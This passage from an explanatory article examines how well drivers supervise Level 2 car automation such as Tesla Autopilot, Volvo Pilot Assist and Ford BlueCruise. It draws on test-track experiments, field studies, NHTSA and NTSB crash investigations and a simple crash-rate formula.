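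| Hands-on-wheel requirement | Holding | No detectable effect on the test track; fewer non-responses among distracted drivers in a simulator |
| Take-over request before the conflict | All four | None of 33 drivers crashed, but the car must know about the problem in advance |
| Driver keeps steering | Holding and expecting | None of 15 drivers with cruise control crashed; they had no steering assistance |
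| Backup automation | Looking and expecting | 3 non-responses in 102 encounters, but 45 collisions |
| Driverless operation | None, as there is no supervisor | Waymo reports fewer injury crashes than human drivers have |

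## From the test track to public roads

The 28% crash rate from the test track is the chance of a crash once a driver is heading for an obstacle that the car has missed. Most drives on public roads contain no such obstacle. Crashes per kilometre therefore depend both on how often the car misses a conflict and on how often the driver then fails to intervene:

crashes per km = missed conflicts per km × chance that the driver fails

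### Fewer missed conflicts, worse supervisors

Nobody knows how often cars on sale miss a conflict, so the figures below are only an illustration. Suppose that a car misses one conflict per 100,000 km, and that its drivers fail as often as those on the test track. The carmaker then improves the car, and drivers supervise it less well:

| Car | Missed conflicts | Drivers who fail | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
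| Original | 1 per 100,000 km | 28% | 1 per 357,000 km |
| Misses half as many | 1 per 200,000 km | 60% | 1 per 333,000 km |
| Misses a tenth as many | 1 per 1,000,000 km | 100% | 1 per 1,000,000 km |

In the last row, no driver ever intervenes, yet there are 64% fewer crashes than with the original car. The more reliable car can therefore be safer even if Bainbridge is right that reliable automation makes people worse supervisors.

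Crashes fall whenever missed conflicts fall by a larger factor than the drivers' failure rate rises. A failure rate of 28% can rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.28, or 3.6, so a carmaker that eliminates more than 72% of missed conflicts would reduce crashes whatever its drivers do. If drivers supervised well to begin with and only 2% failed, their failure rate could rise fiftyfold, and the carmaker would have to eliminate more than 98% of missed conflicts to be sure of reducing crashes. A modest reduction in missed conflicts could increase crashes, as the middle row shows.

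Some evidence suggests that people miss hazards more often when hazards are rare, even without automation. The US accident investigation agency NTSB cites two laboratory experiments in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In one, half of the road scenes contained a hazard, and participants could detect most hazards from less than half a second of video. In the other, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and participants missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. But participants watched brief clips rather than supervising a car for hours, and a hazard in every hundredth scene is still far more common than one per 100,000 km.

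The formula also ignores differences between kinds of conflict. The 28% comes from one kind, on an empty track with a soft obstacle. A stopped lorry visible for ten seconds would have a different failure rate. A full calculation would multiply the two numbers for each kind of conflict and add the results. Drivers may also respond to a better car by using it more, or on harder roads. Total crashes could then rise even if crashes per kilometre on any given road fell.

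### Is it safer than driving manually?

Without automation, the driver has to deal with every conflict, including those that the car would have handled. If both drivers meet the same conflicts, supervised automation is safer when:

share of conflicts the car misses × chance that the supervising driver fails < chance that a manual driver fails

Suppose the car misses one conflict in ten, and supervising drivers crash in 28% of those. Then 2.8% of all conflicts end in a crash, and automation is safer only if manual drivers would crash in more than 2.8% of them. None of the 15 test-track drivers who steered for themselves crashed, but 15 drivers are far too few to show whether the manual crash rate is above or below 2.8%.

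Crash rates on public roads are more useful here because they reflect everything the car and the driver do. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group. The study compared Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 systems to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not have lower crash rates, and the institute concluded that Level 2 systems are mainly a convenience.

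This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it could easily miss a real effect. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, and their owners did not have the automation on all the time. If they used it for a tenth of their driving, a system that halved the crash rate while on would lower the car's overall rate by only 5%, and one that doubled it would raise the overall rate by 10%.

### Four weeks with a Volvo S90

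Missed conflicts are too rare on public roads for researchers to wait for them, so most field studies measure whether drivers are paying attention. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024; journal version 2025), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 people in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks each. After about 90 minutes of training, the participants drove the car as they would their own. Its Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, required hands on the wheel.

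Analysts went through the video of motorway driving and noted when participants were doing something that needed their eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the participants into three groups according to which version they had. The table gives the share of driving time spent on such activities:

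| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B did less of this with the automation than without it, but in the last two weeks they did more. Group C did about twice as much with the automation as without it from the start. Drivers seem to have relaxed as they got used to a car that works well, group C sooner than the others.

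These numbers are less reliable than they look. In weeks 3 and 4, group A used Pilot Assist for only 1.0 hour in total and group B for 0.6 hours, less than four minutes per person. Group B's increase came entirely from activities such as eating and grooming, while its use of phones and screens fell from 6.7% to 1.3% of the time. In the last two weeks, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in all activities combined was statistically significant only for group B.

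Participants also chose when to switch the automation on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may turn on Pilot Assist first, in which case the automation did not cause the distraction, although it may have made eating seem safe. Group C also drove more than twice as much as either of the other groups, used different software, and received training that emphasised the system's benefits rather than its limitations. The training may have affected how they drove, since optimistic training made people in the Virginia Tech experiment more likely to take their hands off the wheel. But the other differences between the groups make it impossible to tell how much of group C's behaviour came from the training.

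Reagan and colleagues cite other field studies in which drivers using Level 2 systems spent more time looking down or inside the car, so the evidence for the general pattern is not limited to these 29 people. Nkusi and colleagues point out that the Volvo trials used 2017 systems, whose driver monitoring differed from that of newer ones. More importantly, someone holding a coffee can still watch the road closely and be ready to intervene.

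### "Functional vigilance" in Teslas

The strongest evidence that drivers supervise well comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a study by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. They filmed people driving Teslas on public roads, with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, switched on for 34.8% of the distance. They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash.

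Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives a slightly different total of 8,682 and breaks down how drivers responded:

| Driver's response | Share of tricky situations |
|---|---|
| Acted before the problem developed | 90.6% |
| Responded in time | 4.5% |
| Responded slowly or missed it | 0% |
| Other | 4.9% |

Fridman and colleagues conclude that trust in Autopilot did not lead these drivers to supervise it badly. They define "functional vigilance" as both noticing important signals and judging when to let the car drive and when to take over. A driver who glances at a phone on an empty motorway but takes over well before a junction could count as vigilant. Functional vigilance is arguably a better measure of safety than the percentage of time drivers spend looking ahead.

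Zero failures in more than 8,000 situations seems hard to reconcile with 21 crashes among 76 drivers. One reason for the difference is that the researchers found the situations by starting from disengagements, and in most cases the driver had already acted. A driver who saw an obstacle and left Autopilot on would not have produced a disengagement. Such a failure could have shown up as a crash, but the data contained no crashes.

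The absence of crashes is not very informative either. According to Rei, the cars covered 323,384 miles in all, so they drove about 181,000 km on Autopilot. With the original car in the illustration above, which crashes once per 357,000 km, the expected number of crashes over that distance is:

181,000 ÷ 357,000 = 0.51

The chance of having no crashes is e^(−0.51), or 60%, so the researchers would probably have seen none even if more than a quarter of drivers failed to intervene whenever the car missed a conflict.

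The journalist Edward Niedermeyer raises further objections in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. Some participants drove MIT's cars, after checks of their driving and criminal records and more training than a buyer would normally get. Others drove their own Teslas. The researchers recruited these owners partly through online forums, where many members are enthusiasts who might want to make Autopilot look safe. Niedermeyer admits to a personal bias because Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, but that doesn't make the facts about recruitment less relevant.

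Fridman and colleagues suggest that Autopilot's faults may have kept drivers alert. People who often see the car make mistakes have good reason to watch it, as did the drivers in the Munich simulator who had experienced the system's limits. If so, drivers might be less vigilant with a better system. The Drive quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users, which he blames mainly on complacency.

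Interviews with Tesla users also suggest that many take over early. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* counted the reasons 103 users gave for disengagements of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's Level 2 system for city streets. Users cited actual or expected failure of the automation 138 times, and objects or events on the road, including parked cars and debris, 149 times. They cited failing to monitor the car only 19 times.

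Software counted these mentions by looking for pairs of keywords close together, so the counts do not show how many drivers behaved in each way. The users also came from online forums, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers. More fundamentally, drivers can describe the hazards that made them take over, but not those they never noticed. The interviews and the MIT data make it hard to believe that Tesla drivers are generally passive, but they provide little information about the rare conflict that a driver sees and leaves to the car.

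### NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot crashes

Crash investigations provide the opposite kind of evidence, because they start from cases in which the driver did not prevent the crash. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal.

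For 109 frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard:

| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond, compared with three seconds after a test-track cut-out. NHTSA also looked at what drivers did in 135 cases. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. At least 60% of the drivers (82 + 78 − 100) therefore did neither until the last second, if at all.

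NHTSA concludes that these drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving, although they had satisfied Autopilot's checks at the time. Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023 because the checks might not be strong enough. The published figures don't include where the drivers were looking, although distraction is the obvious explanation when a hazard has been in view for ten seconds.

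A driver who was watching and waiting for the car to brake could have left the same record. A car travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) that brakes at 5.5 m/s², as the car in Experiment 1 did, needs to start this long before a stationary obstacle:

33.3 ÷ (2 × 5.5) = 3.0 seconds

A driver who expected braking of this kind would have no reason to worry until then, even if the obstacle had been visible for ten seconds. On the test track, too, the drivers who crashed never braked, and about half of them never steered. The Autopilot data therefore confirm that drivers on public roads fail to intervene when they have time to, but not that they fail for the same reason as drivers on the test track.

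### Two BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB had more detailed records for two crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at about 120 km/h when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda's position was in the line of sight for about 12 seconds. The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station and spent most of the last five seconds looking at the centre screen. The driver looked at the road for about a second in total, or no more than 0.4 seconds by another count in the same report.

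The car had warned this driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. During the last five seconds it rated him as attentive, because a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds restarted its timer. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention, which shows that a driver's own account may be unreliable.

Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E drove through roadworks at about 117 km/h in a 72 km/h zone and hit one of two stopped cars. Two people died. The car it hit would have been visible for about five seconds if nothing blocked the view. The Ford's camera recorded the driver's gaze as on the windscreen throughout that time, as in many of the test-track crashes. But a photograph from the same camera showed what looked like a phone in the driver's hand, between their eyes and the road. The driver was also drunk, with an estimated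 blood alcohol level around twice the legal limit.

NTSB blames distraction and overreliance on the automation in both cases, along with alcohol and possibly cannabis in Philadelphia. Its evidence for distraction is strong in San Antonio and good in Philadelphia. Overreliance is harder to establish from recordings of gaze and speed, and NTSB could not interview either Ford driver. People also look at screens and drive drunk in ordinary cars, so these two drivers might have crashed even without BlueCruise.

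Neither crash clearly matches the cut-out experiments. In San Antonio, a car ahead of the Ford changed lanes to avoid the stopped Honda, but it was too far ahead to have hidden the Honda until the last moment. In Philadelphia, another car swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash. The Ford's module saved only two seconds of data on the traffic ahead, so the NTSB could not determine whether the swerve suddenly revealed the stopped vehicles.

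The crashes show that a missed conflict can be a design decision. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control deliberately does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, and both cars were going faster than this. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system but did not mention this limit, so it was not a declared limitation. Drivers could therefore have wrongly expected the car to slow down for a stopped vehicle at motorway speed without being careless.

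Ford's reason was that sensors sometimes mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. NHTSA investigated drivers' complaints that their Teslas slowed abruptly at higher speeds with nothing ahead, but closed the inquiry after finding little demonstrated hazard. Carmakers have to balance missed conflicts against false alarms, and Ford chose to rely on the driver at high speed.

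US rules will soon limit that choice. From September 2029, most new cars will need emergency braking that avoids hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and at least brakes at up to 90 mph (145 km/h). The NTSB calculates that if a car could just stop from 62 mph, a car that began braking at the same distance from 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%. In the formula, this would reduce both missed conflicts and the harm from those that remain, without requiring drivers to supervise better.

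NTSB published its findings in March 2026 and asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring and require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It also asked the US government to set standards for Level 2 systems. Carrier Management (2026) reports that NHTSA has also been investigating BlueCruise since 2025.

### Why crash files cannot give a failure rate

Investigators can't calculate how often drivers fail to intervene from crash files alone, because the files don't include the missed conflicts in which drivers intervened successfully. The 211 frontal Autopilot crashes that NHTSA examined could have occurred at very different failure rates. If all 211 came from missed conflicts and drivers failed in 28% of such conflicts, then drivers intervened successfully about 540 times. If they failed in only 1%, they intervened successfully about 20,900 times.

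The finding that most drivers acted late or not at all has the same weakness, because drivers who braked early enough mostly had no crash and so are not in the data.

Even the crash records are incomplete. Since 2021, carmakers have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on in the 30 seconds beforehand. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, and no other carmaker had reported more than 99. NTSB thinks much of this gap comes from how the companies find out about crashes. Most of Tesla's reports started with data the car sent automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB called.

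Tesla's count is also incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data about crashes in which an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes that police record. Comparing brands by their number of reports would therefore penalise the company that collects the most data.

The NTSB wants all new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes and to record what the automation and the driver-monitoring system were doing. This would make the crash counts more complete, but it would not by itself show how many conflicts drivers resolved.

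Crashes that drivers prevented are hard to count, even with a recording of every drive. When a driver brakes early for a stopped car, the recording doesn't show whether the automation would have braked a second later. In the MIT data, more than 90% of responses to tricky situations were early in this way. Researchers would have to simulate what the car would have done in each case, count the cases that would have ended in a crash, and compare that number with the actual crashes in the same fleet.
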